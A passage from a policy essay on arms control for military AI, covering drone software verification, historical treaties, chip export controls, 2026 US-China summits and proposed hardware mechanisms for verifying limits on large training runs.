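Such a method would show only what was installed on the day of the inspection. Sending a 14-megabyte model over a 10-megabit connection takes about 12 seconds, and changing the conditions under which a weapon attacks takes less time. Armies also need to update their software often. The Ukrainian company Zvook runs a network of microphones that recognises aircraft by their sound. When a new type of drone appears, the company collects recordings for about a week, retrains the model and upgrades every station remotely.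 An army could use a similar remote update to make a depot of supervised weapons autonomous just before a war.

Lamberth and Scharre consider fitting weapons with devices that alert inspectors to any change in the software. They point out that this needs further technical progress and could backfire, because a harmless update during a crisis would look like a violation. A monitoring device might be worth installing on a warship, but it would be harder to justify on each of the 50,000 Shrikes that Ukraine is to receive within months, since each will probably fly only once.

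### Limits on size, range and behaviour

Their alternative is to limit features that outsiders can see and owners cannot easily change, such as size, weight, range or warhead, rather than software. Cold War treaties did something similar. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads, because a missile is easier to identify than its payload.

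Limits on size and range are a poor fit for small drones because their owners can easily modify them. A second engine helped increase the Molniya's range from 30–40 kilometres to as much as 80. Russian engineers made a reconnaissance version of the V2U by replacing its warhead with batteries, and Ukrainian soldiers turn a scouting quadcopter into a bomber by adding an explosive and a release mechanism. An inspector could count thousands of unarmed drones in one building and miss the explosives in another. These limits make more sense for large uncrewed aircraft and ships, which take much longer to build and are harder to hide.

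Lamberth and Scharre give the example of a ban on all armed small drones. Such a ban would be clear and would remove the need to distinguish drones that use AI from those that don't. Lamberth and Scharre also find that complete bans have generally held up better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. But states would have to give up remotely piloted drones as well, which Ukraine builds by the million to make up for its shortage of soldiers. By the same historical evidence, states mostly give up weapons they do not value much. A ban might attract countries that don't rely on such drones, but neither army in Ukraine would accept it while the war lasts, and soldiers could still arm civilian drones in a workshop.

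Rules on behaviour would limit what weapons do in view of others without restricting the weapons themselves. Lamberth and Scharre suggest rules for how autonomous naval vessels should act near other ships and how they should signal that they are about to use force. This is the most practical of the proposals for peacetime, because the other navy would see a violation as it happened, without inspecting anything. The rules still could not guarantee future behaviour, because a software update can change it.

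The idea works less well for attack drones. Governments could require an armed drone to stay in contact with its operator, and radio sensors would often detect a violation, as they did in Zaporizhzhia. But armies fit terminal guidance so that a drone can still hit its target after jamming has cut that contact. The rule would forbid the main use of terminal guidance, and the defender could force a violation by switching on a jammer. Mistakes could also end restraint that both sides wanted, for example if a recognition model mistook a bus for an army lorry. In 1940 Britain and Germany were avoiding attacks on each other's cities until German bombers went off course and hit central London by accident, and Britain bombed Berlin in reply.

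### Functions fixed in hardware

Engineers could prevent later changes by building the permitted functions into the hardware. Lamberth and Scharre mention read-only memory, whose contents the owner cannot overwrite, and application-specific chips, whose circuits perform one fixed task. A missile might contain a chip that can follow a target an operator has marked but cannot search for targets itself. An inspector could then check a sample of chips and have some confidence that they would work the same way a year later.

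Fixing the model would make the army's weapons perform worse. Recognition models need a steady supply of new pictures as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys, so a fixed model would soon be out of date. The designers could instead fix only the rule that an operator must mark the target and leave the recognition software open to updates, but the inspector would then have to make sure that the software could not bypass the rule.

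A fixed chip also wouldn't prevent the owner from adding another computer. Ukrainian companies sell guidance modules smaller than a bar of soap that fit many kinds of drone and need little more than power, a camera image and a connection to the flight controller. To rule this out, the manufacturer would have to seal the whole weapon so that inspectors could detect tampering. That might be affordable for a cruise missile or an uncrewed ship, but it would hardly be affordable for a drone made of foam and plywood.

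## What an arms control agreement would need and why denying chips does not supply it

A government could seal a missile's permitted functions into its hardware, but would do so only if it wanted the limit and expected its rivals to respect it too. Lamberth and Scharre studied cases from medieval crossbow bans to New START to find when this happens.

### When states accept limits

Lamberth and Scharre consider a limit desirable when a weapon's horror outweighs its military value. A weapon may be horrible because it is cruel, kills civilians indiscriminately or makes war more likely. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, yet most of the world has given up chemical weapons while the nuclear powers keep their nuclear arsenals. Lamberth and Scharre attribute this to the political power that nuclear weapons bring and chemical weapons do not. They conclude that arms control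 succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable.

States also have to be able to keep the limit they want, which depends on four conditions. The historical cases below come from Lamberth and Scharre, and the last column applies each condition to military AI:

| Condition | Historical case | Military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules | Before the First World War, states banned gas released from projectiles. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters, which the wording technically allowed. | Governments have no agreed definition of AI. |
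| Ability to comply | Submarines had to surface and warn a merchant ship before sinking it. Germany tried this at first, but even lightly armed ships could attack a surfaced submarine. | A drone that must stay in radio contact breaks the rule as soon as the enemy jams it. |
| Ability to verify | In SALT I, the superpowers limited their long-range missiles and watched each other with their own intelligence services. | Software is invisible from outside. |
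| Few parties | Only two governments had to agree on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. | Two countries lead in frontier models, but many can put AI on a drone. |

Fear of retaliation keeps states to a limit more reliably than law does. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which one side's breaches of the laws of war almost always led the other side to commit its own. Morrow concluded that "Unilateral restraint is rare." Mutual restraint can work even without a formal agreement. During the Cold War, both superpowers held back in deploying anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs.

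Limits on military AI also do badly on desirability. Many armed forces expect AI to transform war and are reluctant to give it up before they know what it can do. States have found it easier to ban weapons that their forces did not yet rely on, such as blinding lasers, but Russia and Ukraine already rely on AI-guided drones.

An agreement looks more achievable for uses of AI that frighten the countries that have them as much as their enemies, such as letting AI decide whether to launch a nuclear strike. But as Lamberth and Scharre point out, an adversary probably could not observe whether a nuclear command system complied. The understanding Bessent announced in November 2026, on keeping humans involved in military decisions, has the same weakness.

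### The trade-off between transparency and security

An inspector has to see enough to know that the other side is keeping the agreement, but what the inspector sees could also help in a war. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Lamberth and Scharre quote, consider this trade-off an important obstacle to arms control. In simplified form, a state can accept monitoring at level *m* only if

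*B* > *C*(*m*) + *S*(*m*)

*B* is what the state gains from mutual restraint, *C* is its expected loss from cheating that the monitoring misses, and *S* is the harm from what foreign inspectors learn about its forces. More monitoring lowers *C* but raises *S*. Suppose *B* is 10. Light monitoring might leave *C* at 9 and *S* at 3, while intrusive monitoring might reduce *C* to 2 but raise *S* to 12. The state would reject both, even though it wanted the limit, because the combined losses of 12 and 14 exceed the gain.

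In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that both costs depend on how a technology's civilian and military uses are related. The first aspect of this relationship is what they call distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on whether the military version looks different, whether it is developed or deployed differently, and how long conversion takes. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that cargo ships lack, so rivals need little monitoring to recognise one.

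The second property, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology exposes many other secrets. An inspector who visits a shipyard to count battleships also sees the other ships there.

Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. But nuclear technology has few uses, and governments keep it separate from most of their other activities, so nuclear inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's forces. When West Germany discussed inspections with the United States in 1967, its officials worried about industrial espionage in their nuclear industry but did not raise any wider military risk.

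Vaynman and Volpe applied this scheme to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some technologies changed character over time, which gives 29 episodes in all. Counting the episodes in which states reached some agreement, or victors imposed one, gives this result:

| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | 2 of 2 (for example, long-range rockets since 1970) | 3 of 6 (for example, nuclear technology) |
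| Many uses | 16 of 16, including 3 imposed on defeated countries (for example, warships) | 1 of 5 (biotechnology since 1953) |

They call the bottom right cell the dead zone. Besides biotechnology, it contains cyber weapons, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970 and drones since 2006. The only arms control agreement in this cell is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

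The counts support the first property much better than the second. States reached agreements in all 18 episodes where military use was easy to distinguish, but in only 4 of the other 11. Among those 11, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as that between 3 of 6 and 1 of 5, in the same direction, about a third of the time. The classification also involves judgement, since modern biotechnology and chemical technology have the same scores (low military and high civilian integration) but only biotechnology is in the dead zone.

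The chemical case matters for AI because arms control succeeded there in a large civilian industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has intrusive inspections, which chemical companies pressed to limit so they could protect their trade secrets. AI companies would presumably do the same.

The case histories are stronger evidence than the counts. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, which limited long-range missiles. In the same months, they made little progress on banning anti-satellite weapons. General hostility between the two governments can't explain why one negotiation succeeded and the other failed. The Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Reagan administration later told Congress that inspections could reveal sensitive information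 and create "an unacceptable risk".

A technology can also become easier to control. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles, but the United States insisted on inspecting both missile and space-launch sites, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in hardened silos while space rockets still used open launch pads, so American intelligence could tell them apart from a distance, and the United States dropped its demand for inspections.

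### Chips, weights and drones in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges". Evidence of military use would be buried in the code, and states would be afraid to disclose code that also reveals how their other weapons and commercial products work. This treats AI as a single technology, but its parts raise somewhat different problems:

| | How to tell military from civilian use | What an inspection might reveal |
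|---|---|---|
| Data-centre chips | By the programs they run, since the hardware is the same | The work of every company and ministry that uses the site |
| Model weights | Often not at all, since one file can serve a hospital and a headquarters | The model itself |
| On-board AI | By its training and its conditions for attacking | Which targets the weapon fails to recognise |

All three have many civilian uses and growing military ones, which puts them in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe score semiconductors and high-performance computers this way in their online appendix, but they left both out of their data because neither is a weapon in itself and because states had little to gain from mutual limits on them. Their finding about the dead zone therefore doesn't rest on any attempt to limit chips. If governments came to fear what very large models could do, they might have more to gain from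 mutual limits than before.

An agreement based on chips could also avoid having to distinguish military from civilian uses. It could limit all very large training runs, so inspectors would have to find and count large clusters but not judge their purpose. This would also restrict civilian AI, which governments hope to avoid by regulating only military use. Inspectors would still need some access, but states have often restricted what inspectors can see. Under the Korean armistice of 1953, for example, inspectors counted weapons only at designated ports of entry.

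Model weights are the hardest to inspect, because an inspector who can read a model file can also copy it, so an inspection meant to contain a military model could spread it.

Under this scheme, it is better to limit the vehicle than the on-board AI software, at least for cruise missiles, which have few civilian counterparts. Small drones, however, are themselves in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe also suggest rules on behaviour, as Lamberth and Scharre do, but other states can respond to a violation only after it has done its damage.

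### What a supplier's refusal leaves out

Export controls avoid most of the trade-off because they don't require the target country to agree to inspections. Lamberth and Scharre include restrictions on chips among their options for AI arms control, and thought in 2023 that such a system could work against frontier developers even if some chips got through. But refusing to sell chips creates none of the reciprocity that they consider the main reason for states to comply.

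The American chip controls don't limit what the US armed forces may build, and they give China no reward for restraint. If the PLA gave up every autonomous weapon, a Chinese company would still need the same licence for the same chip, because the requirement depends on the chip's performance and the buyer's country. China can reduce the effect of the controls by smuggling or renting chips, or by making its own, but not by changing its military conduct.

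When a country is denied chips, the response with the most lasting effect is to make its own. Lamberth and Scharre observed that the controls gave toolmakers a financial reason to redesign their machines without American technology so that they could sell to China. At the time, the controls affected only about 1% of the Chinese chip market, and China imported more than $400 billion worth of chips a year. As chips that were once advanced become ordinary, the restricted share of the market grows, and so does the reward for supplying it. If both sides agreed to a limit, neither would have this reason to build a separate industry.

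### Three coalitions of suppliers

The United States has organised export controls with other suppliers since the start of the Cold War. Three of these coalitions show what difference a bargain makes:

| | Target | What the target gets in return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom (1949–1994) | The Soviet bloc and China | Nothing | It slowed the transfer of Western computers and machine tools, and ended after the Cold War. |
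| Nuclear Suppliers Group (since 1975) | Non-nuclear states that refuse full inspections, with an exception for India | Civilian nuclear technology, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | It helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (since 1987) | Any country seeking missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction | Nothing by treaty, though some targets later became members | It helped end some missile programmes but not others. |

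CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, is the closest precedent for the chip controls. Its members agreed not to sell certain goods to named adversaries, but some goods got through. In the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines for making quieter submarine propellers. It got permission by describing them as a simpler model. Soviet computers still fell years behind Western ones, but the planned economy was surely part of the reason, so it is hard to know how much of the gap CoCom caused.

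The superpowers negotiated SALT, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and START while the CoCom export embargo was in force. The embargo evidently didn't prevent arms control, but the treaties came from separate negotiations in which both sides gave up weapons and could check on each other.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group began after India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The group supports the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most of its targets have joined. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. Since 1992 the group has generally supplied nuclear goods only to countries that let inspectors into all their nuclear facilities, so a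 country can get the goods by changing its behaviour.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Fewer did, but suppliers' refusal to sell was not the only reason, because American alliances also reduced demand for the weapons. Even combined with a bargain, refusal to sell did not stop Pakistan or North Korea from getting them.

The Missile Technology Control Regime has had mixed results. It helped end Argentina's Condor II missile programme, but North Korea, Iran and Pakistan all developed missiles, partly with help from abroad. The regime has sometimes been able to offer membership in place of a treaty bargain. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa gave up missile programmes and joined in the 1990s. India, which had long been sceptical of supplier regimes, joined in 2016. The American chip controls don't offer China a comparable path to membership.

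### What weakens such a coalition

CoCom's successor is the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its control lists apply to all destinations, and its members include Russia, which had been CoCom's main target. Members decide by consensus, so Russia has a say in what the others jointly control, even though it is under severe export controls itself. Bromley and Maletta report in a June 2026 SIPRI backgrounder that Russia has been using its veto to block additions to the lists. Several major proposals have failed since 2022.

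Governments have responded by adding new items to their national control lists. They discussed controls on semiconductors, quantum computers and additive manufacturing in the Wassenaar Arrangement, then adopted them separately or through the European Union. This is faster, but supplier countries then have to align their rules one by one, as the United States had to do with Japan and the Netherlands. Each country that joins gives up sales that another might take, which is one of the Dutch government's and ASML's objections to the MATCH Act.

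The United States has also become less involved in the shared export control system. According to SIPRI, the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings in March 2025 and sharply reduced contacts with foreign governments. The United States has used export controls as leverage in trade talks. Bromley and Maletta fear that controls aimed at particular countries, or at commercial gain, will make all export controls look less legitimate, including those on weapons of mass destruction.

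China also has chokepoints. It dominates the refining of rare earths, which are used in magnets for electric motors and missile fins, and produces nearly all the world's primary gallium, a metal used in radar chips. It has expanded its export controls on such materials since 2023. The first part of a 2024 notice bans exports of dual-use goods to American military users. The second part generally bans exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to any American buyer and tightens checks on graphite, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

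The notice combines an end-user control with a country-wide one, much like the American rules on chips. The country-wide control has been suspended since November 2025, but the ban on military users is still in force, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms.

China introduced separate controls on rare earths in April 2025, in response to American tariffs. Aaj News' *White House gets small rare earth win* reports that the controls have disrupted aerospace and chip manufacturing in the United States. Companies that apply for licenses have to explain what they need and why, which SIPRI says has given China a far more detailed picture of who depends on its products. Other countries could probably replace Chinese refineries sooner than China can replace ASML's machines, but until they do, each new American restriction on chips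 risks a shortage of materials that the US military needs.

### The summits of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and none of the meetings produced a known agreement on chip controls.

The United States and China had already reached a trade truce in South Korea in October 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists a Chinese commitment to "effectively eliminate" current and proposed controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. Both sides suspended some restrictions, including the American extension of controls to affiliates of listed companies.

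China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* says the United States and China agreed in Beijing in May 2026 on a Board of Trade to oversee trade in non-sensitive goods, which leaves out advanced chips. According to EPINOVA, the United States had reportedly cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy H200s, but deliveries were still pending. These were licences under American rules, which the United States can change without China's consent.

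The meeting also did not settle the dispute over minerals. According to Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), the American summary said that China would address shortages, while China maintained that its controls were lawful and that it reviewed compliant applications for civilian use. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) also found that the two accounts differed on what would happen next with rare earths.

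The September meeting in Washington started a dialogue on AI but left technology competition unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). The meeting also extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that American officials complained of shortfalls in rare earth deliveries.

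Three days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the United States restricted remote access to AI chips. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said this ran counter to what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The meeting was still friendly, and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports agreement on basic safeguards for AI. But Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes continuing disputes over chips, and EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) found no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology.

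China did not immediately carry out its threat of countermeasures. On 24 November it extended the suspension of its minerals ban, but only until 27 January 2027, 17 days after the truce runs out. A Chinese trade researcher told Global Times that the extension showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". The extension also leaves China able to use the threat in the next round of talks.

These deals show that the two countries can practise mutual restraint in imposing trade restrictions. Only two parties have to agree, companies notice quickly when a shipment stops, and each side can retaliate in kind. But none of the deals offers fewer chip controls in exchange for limits on military AI.

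### How denial could help an agreement

Denying chips can still help a government that wants arms control, for example by gaining time, since states find it easier to give up a weapon before their forces depend on it. But the American lead in model capability is about seven months, far less than the two years that the experts in Geneva have just to draft an instrument. The delay is longer for very large clusters, because China cannot yet make its own advanced lithography machines. The extra time helps only if governments use it to negotiate. Lamberth and Scharre count more than 15 arms control meetings among leading military powers between 1868 and 1938, many with modest results.

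Chip controls could also limit the number of countries that an agreement needs. Any pair of countries that distrust each other can cause trouble, and the number of pairs grows from one with two parties to 45 with ten. If chip controls kept frontier training to the United States, its allies and China, Washington and Beijing could agree first and bring in others later. The superpowers did something similar with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to scholars whom Vaynman and Volpe cite. This approach would not help with small drones or published models.

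The controls could also be something to trade in negotiations. In 1979 NATO decided to station American medium-range missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate about them. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks when the missiles began to arrive in 1983, but in 1987 both sides agreed to destroy all their missiles of that kind. China has reasons to bargain over chips. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that Beijing "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls", according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

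NATO's decision came with an offer, but the United States has not publicly told China what military restraint would get the chip controls lifted. It has eased some controls in trade deals, and each concession leaves less to trade for military limits. The remaining controls also lose bargaining value as Huawei's production grows.

A deal modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty might make better use of the controls. China could receive advanced chips, and servicing for its lithography machines, as long as inspectors could visit its largest data centres. Because chips age and the machines need regular maintenance, the United States could withdraw the benefit after a violation. The drawback is that the PLA could obtain models trained on the chips. To accept inspections, China would have to trust that the supply would continue, but the Trump administration is divided over selling chips abroad,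 according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). The administration reversed its restriction on the H20 in 2025 without citing any change in the PLA's conduct.

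## How chips could be used to check an agreement

If the United States and China agreed to limit very large AI training runs, each would want evidence that the other was keeping to the limit. Barnett describes a plan for using the chips to provide it. Governments would prohibit training above a set amount of compute and move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would track new chips to make sure they went only to those centres, and restrict research that would weaken the limit. Each side would check the other's compliance, and people could keep using existing models.

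Barnett wants to prevent AI that could cause a catastrophe, whoever builds it, so his plan makes no exception for armed forces. The technology it needs is only partly ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The table draws partly on those ratings:

| Step | What inspectors measure | Available now or soon | Still only a design |
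|---|---|---|---|
| Count chips at the factory | Number and type of chips made | Customs data, manufacturers' records | A count that rival states share |
| Register owners | Who holds each chip | Estimates from public sources, national registers | An international register |
| Gather chips in declared data centres | Share of all chips at known sites | Nothing beyond the industry's own concentration | A legal duty to do so |
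| Confirm location | Distance from trusted servers | Software checks | Checks that withstand a hostile government |
| Check what the chips compute | Operations, type of program | Cloud records, inspections | Meters on the chip, proofs of training |
| Look for hidden sites | Cooling, power use, paper trails | Satellite pictures of large sites | Reliable detection of small sites |
| Respond to a breach | Time left before the run ends | Trade and diplomatic penalties | Off-switches that several states control |

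### Counting chips and registering their owners

Counting new chips is the easiest step, because so few factories make them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) start from the rule that any hardware that could be used to break an agreement must be controlled. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to its place in a data centre. If they lost track of chips, governments could halt production as a last resort. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work today and think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is unrealistic for some years.

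The weak point of counting chips to check an agreement is that it needs China's consent. TSMC makes its most advanced chips in places friendly to the United States, but SMIC's factories are in China, and outsiders can only estimate their output. For a full count, China would have to open the plants that American export controls are meant to hold back. The count would show the United States how well those controls were working, which gives China a reason to refuse.

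Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.4 million to smaller or unknown owners elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify many of these owners, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

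Knowing who owns the chips does not show where they are. The data centres that Epoch AI has located hold only 15% of them, although it was looking just for the largest centres. A register would therefore have to begin with declarations from owners, and smugglers will not declare their chips. Barnett also warns that a government expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it takes effect.

### Confirming where the chips are

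Barnett proposes that governments discourage direct sales to small buyers and offer them computing over the internet instead. His plan is based on a 2025 draft agreement that requires monitoring for groups of chips as small as about 16 H100s, the number that a PLA laboratory requested that year. No government requires this monitoring now. The chips are concentrated in large data centres only because that suits the companies that own them.

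To confirm that a chip has stayed where its owner declared it, a trusted server can send it a coded question and time the reply. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, so that another machine can't easily answer for it. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply after *t* seconds puts the chip within

distance = 300,000 × *t* ÷ 2 kilometres

A reply after 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may only mean the network is busy.

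*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, found that software checks of this kind were feasible and fairly cheap. Ansari cites its estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) compares such checks with the alternatives. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, a CSET researcher tells Tavenner (2026) that only two of the five kinds of method, timed signals and physical inspections, were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, timed signals always found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did.

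Nvidia already uses a version of this. Since 30 November 2026 it has required newer cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which uses signal delays and other server data to check whether chips are where they should be. The system covers more than 100,000 chips (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026), or about one in 200 of the world's total.

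Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act, which would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on exported AI chips within a year of becoming law. Negotiators were considering it for the annual defence bill in November, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Rehman objects that the department could settle for periodic inspections, whereas nuclear inspectors rely on visits at short notice. An industry group that includes Nvidia called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but the bill's co-sponsor, Bill Foster, recalls Nvidia staff telling him "yeah, of course we can do this" (*Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports*, Newsroom America, 2026).

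These tools serve export control, but a treaty would also need a monitor that both sides trust. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that defends the Chip Security Act, points out that under the bill companies would receive the location data, rather than government agencies. Beijing would be very unlikely to accept an American company as a neutral monitor, and Washington would have as little reason to trust a Huawei system. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shut-off functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had them.

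Barnett adds that the check must always be on, because if the owner could turn it off, there would be no evidence of where the chip was during that time. Chips would have to stop working if they couldn't confirm their location. Someone with physical access to a chip might also be able to extract its secret key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each chip by tiny differences in its hardware instead of by a key. Their method identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

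Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be used by an American company or by an intermediary with ties to China.

### Checking what the chips compute

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and how much data moves between the chips. Programs can use these records to recognise AI training. Ansari reports 95% accuracy in one set of tests, though nobody has systematically tried the method on customers who disguise their work. The method would also produce many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 computing jobs were AI training, and the program misclassified 5% of the training jobs and 5% of the others, it would flag 95 training jobs and 495 other jobs.

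A meter on the chip could count operations directly. The H100 already has counters for this, but Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, not to prevent an owner from faking the reading. One proposal spreads 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use only about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors, but nobody has manufactured such a chip.

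An alternative to counting is attestation, in which a chip provides a signed record of the software it has loaded. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts, it accepts only approved basic software, then uses the key to sign the record, which an outsider can check without seeing the program. The H100 can do this too, though Nvidia designed the feature to reassure cloud customers about their own data. As of April 2025, it did not yet work across several chips at once, and training a frontier model takes thousands.

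*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most ambitious design. It would seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a second, simpler processor that monitors everything going in and out. This guarantee processor could combine reports from thousands of chips into a single signed statement, for example that a model took less than a certain amount of compute, without giving the exact figure. If someone opened the enclosure, it would erase its keys and could also disable the chip. The design would be public so that rival governments could examine it. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security.

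An inspector can also check a run after the fact. The developer regularly saves the model's weights and records which data it used between one save and the next. The inspector picks some of these stretches at random, repeats the training and compares the results. If a share *f* of the record is false, checking *n* stretches will expose it with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5% of the record is false, 60 checks would expose it about 95% of the time. This assumes that repeating a false stretch reliably exposes it, which Ansari says researchers haven't yet proved. The method also tests only runs the developer has declared.

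To avoid relying on either side's chips, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the cable that connects a whole cluster to the outside world. The proposal does not cover undeclared computers.

Ansari's review warns that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. Meters and similar devices would take 18 months to four years to develop, and then about four more years to become common in data centres. If work started at the end of 2026, they would become common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, chip manufacturing will have spread too widely by about 2032 for governments to insist on such devices.

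The chips' security does not have to be perfect. A government with a good laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but it would struggle to do so on thousands without leaving traces. Ansari therefore suggests aiming for hardware that shows signs of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use. A flaw planted during design or manufacture is a greater danger, because it would affect every chip in a production run.

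Until better devices exist, inspectors can visit the site or, as a last resort, watch the owner disconnect the power. Barnett notes that disconnected chips can't do any useful work, so keeping an agreement this way would require a far greater sacrifice.

### Looking for hidden sites

Everything so far concerns chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding the chips they don't know about is the first part of enforcement to fail as the limit on compute falls. The table combines their account of what is visible with the time each site would need for a training run at two possible limits. The higher limit, 10²⁶ operations, comes from the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, and the lower, 10²⁴, comes from the draft agreement that Barnett uses. The times assume that the chips run at a third of their rated speed.

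| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | What an observer could see | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large cooling plant | 35 days | 8 hours |
| 10,000 | Cooling equipment too large for the building | 351 days | 3.5 days |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those of a hotel or hospital | 9.6 years | 35 days |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 96 years | 351 days |

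Satellite monitoring works well at the higher limit because a site too small to notice would also be too slow. At the lower limit, inspectors would have to find sites a tenth the size of those that satellites can reliably detect. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁴ in a little over four years.

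The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents is uncertain, because it comes from a single experiment. An image-recognition program identified every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, and informants can report what satellites cannot detect. But none of the data centres in the experiment were deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

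### Responding to a breach

Koopmanschap and Barten leave it to others to work out how to respond to a violation, and the other proposals give little detail. Barnett thinks states must expect real consequences for violations, including military force in extreme cases. Fujimoto and Benz cite a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate AI.

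A milder possibility is to build the penalty into the chip. The chip would need a new digital licence every few months, and without one it might run at 1% of its normal speed. Ansari thinks this is technically possible after more research but politically doubtful, because whoever issues the licences could switch off another country's industry. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a group of states could hold this power jointly. But a government planning for war would worry about depending on chips that its enemies could vote to disable.

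### Military data centres

Military sites are the largest gap in using chips to check an agreement. Barnett warns that states might have large numbers of AI chips in sensitive military data centres and be unwilling to let others track them. Even a government with no secret training programme would have to prove that to its rivals by opening the places where one might be.

He finds some encouragement in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But those inspectors could count a missile's warheads while covers hid the warheads' design. Data centres allow no equivalent check, because inspectors can learn little about what chips are doing by counting them.

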